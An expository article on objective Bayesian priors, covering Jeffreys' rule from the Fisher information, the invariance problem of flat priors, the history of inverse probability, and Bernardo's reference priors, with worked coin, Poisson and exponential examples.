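# Jeffreys priors and reference priors: how objective Bayesian priors are chosen and why they depend on the experiment

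## Priors, likelihoods and the trouble with a flat prior

Bayesian statistics applies probabilities to unknown quantities as well as to random events. An analyst starts with a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of the unknown before seeing the data, and combines it with the data to get a posterior distribution. The theory specifies exactly how to combine them but gives much less guidance on how to choose the prior. Subjective Bayesians base it on the analyst's own beliefs. Objective Bayesians look for a rule that derives it from the statistical model, so that two people with the same model and the same data reach the same posterior. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys published the best-known such rule in 1946, and the statistician José Bernardo proposed another, the reference prior, in 1979. Both rules average over data that the experiment could have produced,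 so the prior can change with the plan of the experiment even when the observed data stay the same.

### One coin, from prior to posterior

A coin lands heads with unknown probability p, which is the parameter. The sampling model gives the probability of all possible data for each value of p, and it includes the rule for collecting the data. If the plan is n independent tosses, the probability of x heads is C(n, x) pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, where C(n, x) is the number of ways to place x heads among n tosses. For fixed p, this formula gives the probability distribution of x. Once x has been observed, the same formula viewed as a function of p is the likelihood function. Only its shape matters, so factors that don't depend on p can be dropped. Five heads in thirty tosses give the likelihood p⁵(1 − p)²⁵, which peaks at 5/30, or about 0.167.

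Bayes' theorem then states that the posterior density is proportional to the prior density times the likelihood:

f(p | x) = f(p) L(p) / ∫ f(q) L(q) dq

The integral in the denominator only scales the posterior so that its total probability is 1. The coin's posterior is easy to calculate if the prior is a Beta distribution. A Beta(a, b) distribution has a density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ and a mean of a/(a + b). Multiplying this density by the likelihood adds the exponents, so after x heads in n tosses the posterior is Beta(a + x, b + n − x). The flat prior, which has the same density everywhere between 0 and 1, is Beta(1, 1). Five heads in thirty tosses turn it into Beta(6, 26), with mean 6/32, or about 0.188. Splitting the tosses into two batches and using the posterior from the first as the prior for the second gives the same result. Philosophers call replacing the prior with the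 posterior in this way conditionalization.

The posterior also gives intervals. Beta(6, 26) puts 95% of its probability between about 0.07 and 0.34, with 2.5% on either side, so this range is a 95% credible interval. Frequentists, who reserve probability for the outcomes of repeatable experiments, judge intervals by coverage, the share of repeated experiments in which an interval procedure captures the true value. Coverage describes a procedure over all possible data, while a credible interval concerns the data in hand, and the two can differ. *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, by Berger, Bernardo and Sun, gives a small example. Two measurements of a quantity θ each come out at θ + 1 or θ − 1 with equal chance. If they differ, their average is exactly θ. If they agree, the analyst guesses one less than the common value and is right half the time. The procedure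 has 75% coverage, but an analyst who has seen the data should report 100% if the measurements differ and 50% if they agree. A flat prior on θ gives these two figures.

The design of an experiment consists of its sample size, the settings and limits of its instruments, and its stopping rule, which determines when data collection ends and may depend on the data so far. For example, one stopping rule is to toss a coin thirty times, and another is to toss it until the fifth head. Suppose the fifth head arrives on the thirtieth toss. Under the first rule, the probability of five heads in thirty tosses is 142,506 p⁵(1 − p)²⁵, where p is the probability of heads. Under the second, the last toss must be a head and the other four heads can fall anywhere in the first 29 tosses, so the probability is 23,751 p⁵(1 − p)²⁵. The constants cancel in Bayes' theorem, so an analyst who uses the same prior for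 both designs gets the same posterior. This agrees with the likelihood principle, the claim that all the evidence an experiment gives about a parameter lies in the likelihood function of the observed data. The two designs can therefore lead to different posteriors only if the analyst uses a different prior for each.

### Insufficient reason

The oldest rule for choosing a prior is the principle of insufficient reason, whose name comes from remarks by Pierre-Simon Laplace. It gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. With a finite list of possibilities, the result depends on how one draws up the list. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, repeat an example about whether there is life around the star Sirius. If the possibilities are "life" and "no life", life gets probability 1/2. Splitting "no life"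 into "planets without life" and "no planets at all" lowers that to 1/3. Kass and Wasserman do not find this very serious in practice, because scientific judgement usually settles how finely to divide the possibilities.

The trouble is harder to dismiss for a continuous quantity, where the principle naturally extends to a flat density. Someone who knows nothing about p also knows nothing about p², the chance of two heads in two tosses, and could just as well put the flat density on p² as on p. The statement "p is below 0.5" is the same as "p² is below 0.25", but it has probability 0.5 under the flat prior on p and 0.25 under the flat prior on p².

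Both calculations are correct. A density is probability per unit of length, and squaring stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. The range of p from 0.1 to 0.2 becomes a range of p² only 0.03 wide, while the range from 0.8 to 0.9 becomes one 0.17 wide. Under the flat prior on p each holds probability 0.1, so on the scale of p² the first is far denser. In general, if φ is a smooth function of p that always rises or always falls, then

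density of φ = density of p × |dp/dφ|

A flat prior on p gives φ = p² the density 1/(2√φ), which grows without limit near zero. Conversely, a flat prior on p² gives p the density 2p, which is Beta(2, 1) and favours heads.

The statistician R. A. Fisher made the objection famous with a less obvious change of scale. Fisher (1922), in *Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, defined an angle θ by sin θ = 2p − 1 and remarked that θ measures the degree of probability just as well as p does. A flat prior on θ becomes a density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)) on p. This is Beta(1/2, 1/2), the distribution that Jeffreys' rule would later assign to a fixed number of tosses. Another common scale is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which runs over the whole real line. Duke University's *The Jeffreys Prior*, a set of lecture notes, shows that a flat prior on p has a hump-shaped density on the log-odds scale.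 The density is about five and a half times as high at log-odds 0 as at log-odds 3, so an analyst who claims to have no preference among values of p still favors some log-odds over others.

A flat prior on the log-odds has infinite total mass, because a constant height over an infinite line encloses an infinite area. A prior with infinite total mass is called improper. Bayes' theorem can often still turn it into a proper posterior, one with total probability 1, but the analyst has to check. In terms of p, the flat prior on the log-odds is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), and its posterior is also improper if every toss lands the same way.

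| Flat prior on | Prior on p | Posterior mean of p, 5 heads in 30 | Posterior mean of p, 0 heads in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Beta(1, 1) | 0.188 | 0.200 |
| p² | Beta(2, 1) | 0.212 | 0.333 |
| Fisher's angle θ | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.177 | 0.125 |
| log-odds | 1/(p(1 − p)), improper | 0.167 | none: the posterior is improper |

With thirty tosses, the choice of prior matters little. Berger and colleagues call the gap between 0.188 and 0.177 negligible, given a posterior standard deviation of around 0.07. With three tosses, the proper priors give answers from 0.125 to 0.333, and we cannot tell from the data which scale the prior should be flat on.

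Thomas Bayes defended the flat prior on p in the 1763 essay that introduced the method, but he did not argue from ignorance of p. *When Did Bayesian Inference Become "Bayesian"?* (Fienberg, 2006) explains that he reasoned from the distribution of the number of heads. Under the flat prior, every count from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1), and no other prior achieves this for every n. Because the argument concerns observable counts, relabelling p does not affect it, and some historians hold that it escapes Fisher's objection. Kass and Wasserman reply that the partition problem returns for the counts. Two tosses have three possible counts but four possible sequences, and an analyst could equally well treat the sequences as equally likely. Doing that for every n would force p to be exactly 1/2, and the analyst could then learn nothing about the coin from any run of tosses.

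### The fall of inverse probability

Nineteenth-century writers called reasoning from data back to parameters "inverse probability", which in practice meant Bayes' theorem with a flat prior. Boole, Venn and other critics attacked the flat prior long before Fisher did. Fisher regarded their criticism as decisive, but Zabell (1989), in *R. A. Fisher on the History of Inverse Probability*, examined the writings of the period and found that inverse methods, at least in modified form, stayed respectable until the 1920s. Fienberg's explanation is that no one had a usable, systematic alternative. Fisher (1930), in *Inverse Probability*, similarly attributed the theory's survival to critics who until recently had offered nothing in its place.

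In 1922 Fisher proposed maximum likelihood, which estimates p by the value at which the likelihood peaks. The estimate of p is x/n whether one works with p or with the angle θ. A likelihood is not a density, so changing the parameter introduces no factor |dp/dφ|, and each likelihood value carries over unchanged to the corresponding value of the new parameter. Fisher went on to develop significance tests, and Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed confidence intervals. By 1925 Fisher had concluded that inverse probability "must be wholly rejected" (quoted in Aldrich 2008, *R. A. Fisher on Bayes and Bayes' Theorem*). The reparametrization problem was real, but statisticians seem to have abandoned inverse probability over it only once they had alternatives. Zabell estimates that inverse probability then stayed out of favor for a quarter of a century.

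Jeffreys set out to repair the theory during those years. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2009) describes his 1939 book as a general framework for deriving priors from sampling models. In one of the book's examples, some methods of measuring the charge of an electron give e and others give e², and a conclusion about the charge should not depend on which method is used. For a positive quantity σ, Jeffreys used the improper prior 1/σ. Under the change-of-variables rule, this becomes a multiple of 1/σ² on the scale of σ², so the prior has the same form for both quantities. The French writer Ernest Lhoste had argued for this prior in 1923.

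The recipe works for powers of σ but not for every change of scale, and applied to the coin's p it would treat heads and tails differently. Jeffreys wanted a rule that passes the same test for any smooth relabelling. The test is that applying the rule directly to the new parameter gives the same prior as applying it to the old parameter and then changing variables. His 1946 rule does this using the Fisher information, which measures how sharply data distinguish neighbouring parameter values.

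### What such a prior is for

A prior that passes that test could still serve different purposes. Writers on the subject have had at least three in mind, often without distinguishing them.

One aim of an objective prior is to describe ignorance. In 1931 Jeffreys still held that a proposition has "one and only one probability" on given data, which implies a correct distribution for someone who knows nothing relevant. The flat prior's failure is most serious for this aim, because ignorance of p and ignorance of p² seem to be the same state of mind, but no single distribution is flat on both. Kass and Wasserman show that Jeffreys later loosened his position. He replied "but who needs a definition?" when the subjectivist L. J. Savage observed that nobody had managed to define "know nothing" precisely.

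Another aim is to let the data dominate. In *Reference Analysis*, Bernardo (2005) looks for the prior expected to have the least effect on the posterior for the quantity of interest. He borrows a comparison with a jury, whose members should have no connection with the case so that the testimony outweighs their prior ideas. Such a prior makes sense only relative to an experiment, because the experiment supplies the data.

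The remaining aim is agreement. Jeffreys came to think that if several rules turned out equally good, scientists could choose one by international agreement, as they had chosen units of measurement. Berger and colleagues similarly argue today that there is "no unambiguous objectivity", and that the best one can do is find priors with minimal information in some sense and good properties in use, then adopt them by professional consent.

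These aims have different implications for whether a prior should depend on the design of the experiment. If a prior describes ignorance about a coin, it is hard to see why it should change when the experimenter decides to toss until the fifth head instead of thirty times, because nobody has learned anything about the coin. If its purpose is to let the data dominate, we should expect some dependence on the design. A prior adopted as a convention may or may not depend on the design, but its defenders have to show that it performs well and does not mislead.

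Bernardo uses "objective" in a narrow sense, for an analysis that depends only on the observed data and the assumed model, which includes the experimental design. The prior is then a mathematical function of the model, the quantity of interest and the class of priors under consideration, with no input from personal belief. The model itself may still be wrong, and choosing it still takes judgement. Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, grants that subjective choices such as model building typically affect the answer much more than the choice of prior does.

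## Jeffreys' rule: a prior from the Fisher information

Jeffreys' rule starts from the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the likelihood function. Where the log-likelihood is steep, a small change in the parameter makes a large proportional change in the probability of the data. Statisticians call this slope the score. It depends on the data, so to get a quantity that depends on p alone, one averages over all the data that the experiment could produce if p were the true value. Positive and negative scores cancel exactly in that average, so one squares them first. The result is the Fisher information:

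I(p) = E[(d log f(x | p) / dp)²]

Here f(x | p) is the probability of data x, and E stands for the average over x with p held fixed.

For a single toss of the coin there are only two scores to average. A head has probability p, so its log-likelihood is log p and its score is 1/p. A tail has log-likelihood log(1 − p) and score −1/(1 − p). Weighting each squared score by the probability of its outcome gives

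I(p) = p × 1/p² + (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p))

The information is 4 at p = 0.5, about 11 at p = 0.1 and about 101 at p = 0.01. Information from independent observations adds, so n tosses have information n/(p(1 − p)). The reciprocal, p(1 − p)/n, is the variance of the proportion of heads, so that proportion estimates p more precisely where the information is higher. In 100 tosses it typically misses p by about 0.05 if p is 0.5, but by only about 0.01 if p is 0.01.

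### The square root and the proof of invariance

Jeffreys took the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. For the coin this is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The area under that curve between 0 and 1 is π, so the prior density is 1/(π√(p(1 − p))), which is Beta(1/2, 1/2). The number of tosses only multiplies the information by a constant, so it doesn't affect the prior. The density is lowest at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. It puts about 20% of the probability below p = 0.1, where the flat prior puts 10%. In the posterior, the prior acts like half a head and half a tail added to the counts.

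The rule passes the test that the flat prior failed. Let φ be any smooth relabelling of p that always rises or always falls. By the chain rule, the score for φ is the score for p multiplied by dp/dφ. That factor does not depend on the data, so squaring and averaging give

I(φ) = I(p) × (dp/dφ)²

√I(φ) = √I(p) × |dp/dφ|

The second line is the change-of-variables rule for densities, so applying Jeffreys' rule directly to φ gives the same prior as applying it to p and converting the result.

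The log-odds, φ = log(p/(1 − p)), provide a check of this invariance. Let x be 1 for a head and 0 for a tail. The log-likelihood of one toss is xφ − log(1 + e^φ), and its slope with respect to φ is x − p. The average squared slope is the variance of one toss, p(1 − p), so the rule gives a prior on φ proportional to √(p(1 − p)). Converting the prior on p gives the same result, since multiplying 1/√(p(1 − p)) by dp/dφ = p(1 − p) gives √(p(1 − p)). This prior is about 2.4 times as high at log-odds 0 as at log-odds 3, so it is not flat in the log-odds. Invariance guarantees only that both calculations assign the same probability to the same set of coins.

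Without the square root, the two routes would disagree, and the analyst would again have to choose a scale. Setting the prior proportional to I itself would give 1/(p(1 − p)) on the p scale. On the log-odds scale it would give p(1 − p), which converts to the flat prior on p.

In *Lecture 7*, Jordan and McLoughlin (2010) explain that Jeffreys' rule gives the coin's prior more mass near the ends, where the data have the strongest effect, and less near p = 0.5, where the effect is weakest. This explanation holds only on the scale of p. On the log-odds scale, the information is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, so the prior peaks there. An explanation that holds on every scale has to refer to the distributions of the data, as the geometric reading below does.

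### Four more models

The same calculation works for many standard models with one unknown. The Fisher information is the variance of the score, because the score averages to zero. A normal measurement has variance σ², a Poisson count with rate λ has variance λ, and an exponential waiting time with rate λ has variance 1/λ². For the normal standard deviation, the calculation uses the standardized measurement z = (x − μ)/σ, whose square has variance 2.

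| Unknown | Score for one observation | Fisher information | Jeffreys prior | Scale on which it is flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mean μ, σ known | (x − μ)/σ² | σ²/σ⁴ = 1/σ² | constant | μ |
| Poisson rate λ | (x − λ)/λ | λ/λ² = 1/λ | 1/√λ | √λ |
| Exponential rate λ | 1/λ − x | 1/λ² | 1/λ | log λ |
| Normal standard deviation σ, μ known | (z² − 1)/σ | 2/σ² | 1/σ | log σ |

The prior in the last row is the one Jeffreys had already used for positive quantities. Berger and colleagues show that the rule gives a flat prior whenever the parameter only shifts the distribution of the data, and 1/θ whenever the parameter θ only stretches it.

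All four priors are improper, but they usually lead to proper posteriors. With the flat prior on a normal mean, n measurements with average x̄ give a normal posterior centred on x̄ with standard deviation σ/√n. Its central 95% interval has the same endpoints as the usual confidence interval, according to the notes from Duke University. The Poisson prior gives a proper posterior even when the count is zero, since the posterior after n empty intervals is proportional to e^(−nλ)/√λ, which has finite area. A prior of 1/λ would give an improper posterior in that case, because the area near λ = 0 would be infinite.

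λ can be the same physical quantity in the Poisson and exponential rows. A physicist might count a radioactive source's decays over a fixed period or measure the wait until the next decay, and λ is the decay rate either way. But the rule gives the prior 1/√λ for the count and 1/λ for the wait.

Jeffreys' rule also needs the model to be regular, which means, among other things, that the range of possible data must not depend on the parameter. In regular models, the Fisher information, which is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood, also equals minus the average second derivative, and many textbooks define it that way. The two definitions disagree if x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown limit θ. The log-likelihood is then −log θ, so the squared slope is 1/θ², but minus the second derivative is −1/θ², a negative amount of information. Berger and colleagues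 conclude that the rule does not apply to this model.

### Equal mass for equal distinguishability

A way to see what the rule does on every scale at once is to stop measuring the gap between two parameter values along the axis and measure instead how different their predictions are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, using the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Adding the divergences in both directions gives a symmetric version, which for one toss of two coins with chances p and q is

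(p − q) × (log-odds of p − log-odds of q)

For neighbouring values this is approximately I(p)(p − q)², and its square root, √I(p) × |p − q|, serves as a distance between the two coins. Jeffreys' prior gives every short interval a probability proportional to the distance between its endpoints, so short intervals whose endpoints are equally easy to tell apart get equal probability.

The symmetric divergence between a coin with a 50% chance of heads and one with a 60% chance is about 0.041. For coins with 1% and 4% chances it is about 0.043, although the gap in probability is less than a third as wide. The expected number of heads in 100 tosses is 50 or 60 for the first pair and 1 or 4 for the second, but the actual number varies much more for the first pair. Jeffreys' prior gives about 6.4% probability to each range, 50% to 60% and 1% to 4%, while the flat prior gives them 10% and 3%.

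Adding up the small distances gives a scale on which equal steps are equally distinguishable. For the coin it is the angle φ = arcsin √p. Then p = sin²φ and dp/dφ = 2 sin φ cos φ = 2√(p(1 − p)), so

I(φ) = 4p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p)) = 4

The Fisher information is constant in φ, so Jeffreys' prior is flat between φ = 0 and φ = π/2. Fisher's 1922 angle is 2φ minus a constant, so a flat prior on it also gave Beta(1/2, 1/2). Every regular one-parameter model has a scale on which the information is constant, and the table's last column lists it for the other four models.

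Constant information also means that different data mainly move the likelihood curve without changing its width. Thirty tosses with 5 heads give a likelihood whose approximate standard deviation is 0.068 on the scale of p, while 15 heads give 0.091. On the scale of φ, both are 0.091. The statisticians George Box and George Tiao used this property in 1973 to argue that a prior flat on such a scale is noninformative, because it lets the data determine where the posterior lies without favouring some data over others. Kass and Wasserman report that the property holds exactly for very few models, and that only normal and gamma families qualify if the parameter can be any real number and the range of the data is fixed. For other one-parameter models it is an approximation that improves quickly as the sample grows.

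Kass and Wasserman find the geometric argument appealing because it keeps the intuition behind a flat prior but measures distance on a scale taken from the model instead of an arbitrary one. The argument still requires choosing how to measure the difference between distributions, and they point out that other choices can yield other priors. For one coin toss, an analyst could add up the squared differences between the probabilities of each outcome. Two coins with heads probabilities p and q then differ by 2(p − q)², so the distance between them is proportional to |p − q|, and giving equal mass to equal distances produces the flat prior on p. This construction is as invariant as Jeffreys' because it also refers only to the distributions. The reason to favour the Fisher information is that it is connected with the precision of estimates, while squared differences in probability are not.

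### Invariance does not single out the rule

The proof of invariance used very little. It needed the score to pick up a factor dp/dφ and the root to undo the power. Any other even power would do. Raising the score to the fourth power, averaging, and taking the fourth root also produces a quantity that picks up exactly |dp/dφ|. For one toss of the coin, the rule gives

(1/p³ + 1/(1 − p)³)^(1/4)

As p approaches zero, this prior grows like p^(−3/4), faster than Jeffreys' prior, which grows like p^(−1/2). Its density is about 16 times as high at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.5, compared with about 5 times for Jeffreys' prior.

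Multiplying Jeffreys' prior by any quantity that depends on the distribution of the data, and not on how we parameterize it, gives another invariant rule. For example, the chance that two tosses of the coin differ is 2p(1 − p), which has the same value whether we describe the coin by p or by its log-odds. Multiplying by it gives Beta(3/2, 3/2), which is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at the ends, roughly the opposite shape to Jeffreys' prior.

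In *Objective Priors*, Ghosh (2011) considers another alternative, which is to choose the prior that maximises the expected distance between prior and posterior when data are plentiful. Several measures of distance lead to Jeffreys' prior, but the chi-square divergence leads to Beta(1/4, 1/4) for the coin. Ghosh proves that this chi-square rule is also invariant. For exponential waiting times with mean θ, it gives θ^(−3/2), whereas Jeffreys' rule gives 1/θ.

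After no heads in three tosses, the posterior mean of p is 0.071 under Beta(1/4, 1/4), 0.125 under Jeffreys' prior and 0.25 under Beta(3/2, 3/2). An invariant rule gives the same answer however the analyst parameterizes the problem, but more than one rule is invariant. With little data, the choice among them can change the answer by a factor of three.

The case for the square root therefore needs other support, and some comes from how information accumulates. For n independent tosses the Fisher information is n times that of one toss, so the prior is the same for any fixed number of tosses. The fourth power lacks this property. If m(p) is the expected fourth power of the score for one toss, then for n tosses it is

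n × m(p) + 3n(n − 1) × I(p)²

The relative size of the two terms changes with n, so the fourth-root rule gives different priors for three tosses and thirty. As n grows, the second term dominates for any p strictly between 0 and 1, and the prior approaches Jeffreys'. Always using the formula for a single toss would remove this dependence on n, but that fix works only when the experiment consists of identical, independent observations.

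In regular one-parameter models, Jeffreys' prior also maximises the information expected from many repetitions of the experiment, which is the idea behind reference priors. Its one-sided credible intervals come closer to their stated coverage than those of other smooth priors. Together with the stable width of the likelihood, these properties make a good case for using the prior in models with one parameter. But all three are large-sample results, and the prior matters least when the sample is large. They give much weaker grounds for preferring 0.125 to 0.071 for three tosses of a coin.

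### What Jeffreys proposed and where he departed from it

In *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems* (1946), Jeffreys presented the rule to the Royal Society for any number of parameters. With several unknowns, the Fisher information becomes a matrix, and the prior is the square root of its determinant. The Society's two referees said little about the idea. Aitken recommended publication because the mathematics seemed sound, but said Jeffreys' viewpoint was too remote from his own for him to offer useful comments (*Referee's report by Alexander Craig Aitken*, 1945). Whittaker was not greatly impressed, complained about the state of the manuscript and felt he knew too little of the subject to make a definite recommendation (*Referee's report by Edmund Taylor Whittaker*, 1945).

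Jeffreys derives the rule late in the estimation chapter of the third edition of *Theory of Probability* (1961). He starts from two measures of the difference between distributions: the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the densities. For neighbouring parameter values, both reduce to the Fisher information times the squared difference between the values, up to a constant factor. Neither measure depends on the choice of parameterization, so the prior derived from them doesn't either.

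Jeffreys did not treat the result as binding. Earlier in the same chapter he had given separate recipes based on the range of the parameter, with a flat prior for one that can take any real value and 1/σ for a positive one. These recipes sometimes conflict with the rule. For a normal distribution with both mean and standard deviation unknown, the rule gives 1/σ². Jeffreys rejected this prior because it handled the extra unknown badly, and used 1/σ instead. Kass and Wasserman add that he reserved the rule for estimation. When testing whether a probability equals a specified value, he used a flat prior for the alternative.

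Jeffreys also wavers on the coin. According to Robert and colleagues, he first mentions 1/√(p(1 − p)) with little justification, as an alternative to the flat prior and to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's prior, 1/(p(1 − p)), and then remarks that one may as well use the flat one. Once he has the general rule, he calls both the flat prior and Haldane's "rather unsatisfactory". For the Poisson rate he starts with 1/λ and later moves to 1/√λ. The general rule gives a prior immediately for exponential families, a large class of models that includes the coin, the Poisson and the normal, but Jeffreys went back to choosing priors by the range of the parameter. The prior then depends again on how the parameter is labelled, because p runs from 0 to 1 while the log-odds run over the whole real line.

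Robert and colleagues find this surprising because, in their reading, Jeffreys had a consistent and almost universal principle, and set it aside when its results strayed too far from the practice of the time. They also find almost no motivation for the rule in the book apart from invariance. Jeffreys did not connect the Fisher information with the curvature of the likelihood or with what the data can teach about the parameter. They suggest, however, that he saw it as a measure of local discriminating power, because he started from distances between distributions. Kass and Wasserman give the geometry more weight and remark that the short proof of invariance hides where the rule came from. Both readings fit the text, since the distances lead naturally to the square root of the information, but Jeffreys gave little reason for choosing them over others.

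Jeffreys' willingness to overrule his own formula makes more sense given his later view of priors as conventions, since a convention can have exceptions where it works badly. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009) similarly argue in *Rejoinder* that no single noninformative prior will be universally accepted unless statisticians formally agree to use Jeffreys' as a default, much as financial analysts share the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options without believing that it describes real prices.

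In the same reply, Robert and colleagues acknowledge that their commentary had missed a point raised by the statistician Dennis Lindley, who noted that Jeffreys' derivation averages over unobserved data. They call the point crucial because this averaging is how a prior chosen by Jeffreys' rule can violate the likelihood principle.

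## Reference priors: maximising what the data could teach

In 1956, Lindley measured how much an analyst can expect to learn from an experiment by averaging over the data it might produce. Bernardo's 1979 reference prior maximises this expected learning over unlimited repetitions of the experiment. In regular models with one unknown parameter, it is the same as Jeffreys' prior, so it gives a reason for using the square root of the Fisher information that invariance alone could not. It also exists for some models where Jeffreys' formula fails.

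### The information expected from an experiment

Lindley's measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two densities a and b is

KL(a ‖ b) = ∫ a(θ) log[a(θ)/b(θ)] dθ

For discrete distributions, a sum replaces the integral. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely provides log 2, or about 0.693, nats of information.

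Once the data x are in, the divergence of the posterior from the prior measures how far they have moved the analyst. Before the experiment nobody knows x, so Lindley averaged over the data that the analyst should expect:

I(q) = ∫ m(x) KL(q(· | x) ‖ q) dx

Here q is the prior, q(· | x) is the posterior, and m(x) is the probability of x averaged over the prior. I(q) is the mutual information between the parameter and the data.

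Under the flat prior, a head on a single toss of the coin changes the density of p from 1 to 2p, and the divergence is ∫ 2p log(2p) dp = log 2 − 1/2, or 0.193 nats. A tail gives the same divergence by symmetry, so this is also the expected information from one toss. Under Jeffreys' prior, the expected information is 1 − log 2, or 0.307 nats. An analyst with a Beta(50, 50) prior is already confident that the coin is nearly fair and can expect only about 0.005 nats. Two tosses under the flat prior give an expected 0.330 nats, less than twice the amount from one, because the first toss already provides some of the information in the second.

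### Why the repetitions have no end

Bernardo holds the experiment fixed and treats the expected information as a function of the prior. Maximising it for a single run of the experiment gives strange answers. For one toss, the best prior puts half its probability on p = 0 and half on p = 1, because the toss then reveals p exactly and yields the full 0.693 nats. Bernardo and Ramón note in *An Introduction to Bayesian Reference Analysis* that the maximising prior is typically discrete for any fixed number of repetitions, even when the parameter is continuous.

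The definition therefore uses k hypothetical, independent repetitions of the whole experiment and lets k grow without limit. Each repetition follows the same stopping rule as the original, whether that is to stop after thirty tosses or at the fifth head. Endless data would reveal θ exactly, so the information expected from the repetitions is the gap between what the analyst knows now and knowing θ. This gap is called the missing information, and the reference prior is the one that maximises it within the class of allowed priors.

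This is why Bernardo insists that the limit is part of the definition and not an approximation to something else. If we stopped at k = 1,000, we would measure the gap between the prior and partial knowledge, and the answer would depend on that arbitrary cutoff.

The limit creates a difficulty of its own. Pinning down a real number exactly takes an infinite amount of information, so the missing information about a continuous parameter is infinite under every continuous prior. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors*, get round this by comparing priors through differences. They take any bounded range of θ, cut the reference prior q* and a rival q down to that range, and rescale each to total probability 1. The reference prior must then satisfy

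lim [I_k(q*) − I_k(q)] ≥ 0 as k → ∞

for every bounded range and every rival in the class, where I_k is the expected information from k repetitions. It must also be permissible, a condition that guards against misbehaving improper priors.

For the coin, we expect 1,000 tosses to provide about 3.20 nats of information under Jeffreys' prior and 3.04 under the flat prior. For a million tosses, the figures are 6.63 and 6.49. Both keep growing with more tosses, but the difference approaches log π − 1, or about 0.145 nats, in favour of Jeffreys' prior.

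Because the comparison has to hold on every bounded range, narrowing the range does not change the shape of the prior. Someone who knows that p is below 0.5 uses the part of Beta(1/2, 1/2) below 0.5 and doubles its height. The prior also does not depend on n when the data are n independent observations from the same distribution. Berger and colleagues' proof of this assumes that information adds up across repetitions, which is not true in general. Two tosses gave 0.330 nats, not 0.386, which is twice the figure for one toss. The result still holds because k repetitions of n tosses are nk single tosses, and nk grows without limit whenever k does. If the observations depend on one another, as in a time series, the reference prior can change with the sample size.

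### From the definition to a formula

The definition says which prior wins a comparison but not how to find it. The derivation starts by rewriting the expected information. Let E_θ stand for the average over the data from k repetitions when θ is the true value. Then

I_k(q) = ∫ q(θ) {E_θ[log q(θ | data)] − log q(θ)} dθ

The next step gives the first term in the braces a name. Let g_k(θ) = exp(E_θ[log q(θ | data)]), and let c_k be the area under g_k. Dividing g_k by c_k turns it into a density, and

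I_k(q) = ∫ q(θ) log[g_k(θ)/q(θ)] dθ = log c_k − KL(q ‖ g_k/c_k)

A divergence is never negative. If g_k were a fixed function, the information would therefore be largest when the divergence is zero, which means that q is proportional to g_k. In fact g_k contains the posterior, which depends on q, so both terms move when q does. Bernardo and Ramón appeal to the calculus of variations, which leads to the same condition:

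q(θ) ∝ exp(E_θ[log q(θ | data)])

The ratio g_k(θ)/q(θ) is the factor by which the data raise the density at the true value, averaged on a logarithmic scale. If q is proportional to g_k, this factor is the same for every θ, so under the maximising prior the analyst can expect to learn the same amount whichever value is true.

The equation is only implicit, because q appears on both sides. The way out is that the posterior hardly depends on the prior when k is large. One can therefore replace the unknown posterior with h(θ | data), the posterior from any convenient prior h, and compute

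r_k(θ) = exp(E_θ[log h(θ | data)])

reference prior ∝ lim r_k(θ)/r_k(θ₀) as k → ∞

Here θ₀ is any fixed value inside the range. Dividing by r_k(θ₀) removes a factor that grows with k but does not depend on θ.

Berger and colleagues prove that this formula gives the reference prior for one continuous parameter, when the class of allowed priors contains every positive continuous prior with proper posteriors. Their conditions are mild:

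- On bounded ranges, the information expected from k repetitions must be finite.
- The convenient prior h must be positive and continuous, and its posterior must be proper and concentrate on the true value as k grows.
- Each r_k must be continuous, and the ratios must either move in one direction as k grows or stay below a function with finite area on every bounded range.
- The limit must be a permissible prior.

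The formula doesn't require the posterior to approach a normal curve, so it applies more widely than Jeffreys' rule. But it covers only a single unknown parameter, and nuisance parameters need further steps.

### The exponential rate worked in full

Suppose a physicist records the waits between decays of a radioactive source, and each wait x has density λe^(−λx). After k waits with total t, the likelihood is λᵏe^(−λt). With the convenient prior h(λ) = 1, the posterior density is

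h(λ | t) = tᵏ⁺¹ λᵏ e^(−λt) / k!

and its logarithm is

(k + 1) log t + k log λ − λt − log k!

The formula asks for the average of this over t when λ is the true rate. Changing the rate only stretches or shrinks the waits, so u = λt has a distribution that does not depend on λ. Substituting t = u/λ gives

(k + 1) log u − u − log k! − log λ

The terms in u average to a number that depends on k alone. Calling its exponential, together with the factorial, C_k, we get r_k(λ) = C_k/λ, and so

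r_k(λ)/r_k(λ₀) = λ₀/λ

This holds for every k, so it also holds in the limit, and the reference prior is 1/λ, the same as Jeffreys' prior for this model. Starting from h(λ) = λᵃ instead of a constant changes only C_k, which illustrates how little the choice of h matters. By a similar argument, a parameter that only shifts the distribution of the data gets a flat reference prior, provided the flat prior is permissible for the model.

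### Finite lists and regular models

The definition also covers a parameter with a finite number of possible values. Suppose a coin comes from a box that holds three known kinds, with heads probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. Enough tosses would identify the kind with practical certainty, leaving no uncertainty at all. The missing information is then the entropy of the prior,

−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

where qᵢ is the probability of kind i. It is largest when each kind has probability 1/3, at log 3, or 1.10 nats. Bernardo shows that the reference prior is uniform for any finite list, provided that every two values give different distributions for the data. The principle of insufficient reason therefore returns as a special case. It makes no difference that 0.5 and 0.6 are harder to tell apart than 0.2 and 0.5, because unlimited tosses separate both pairs.

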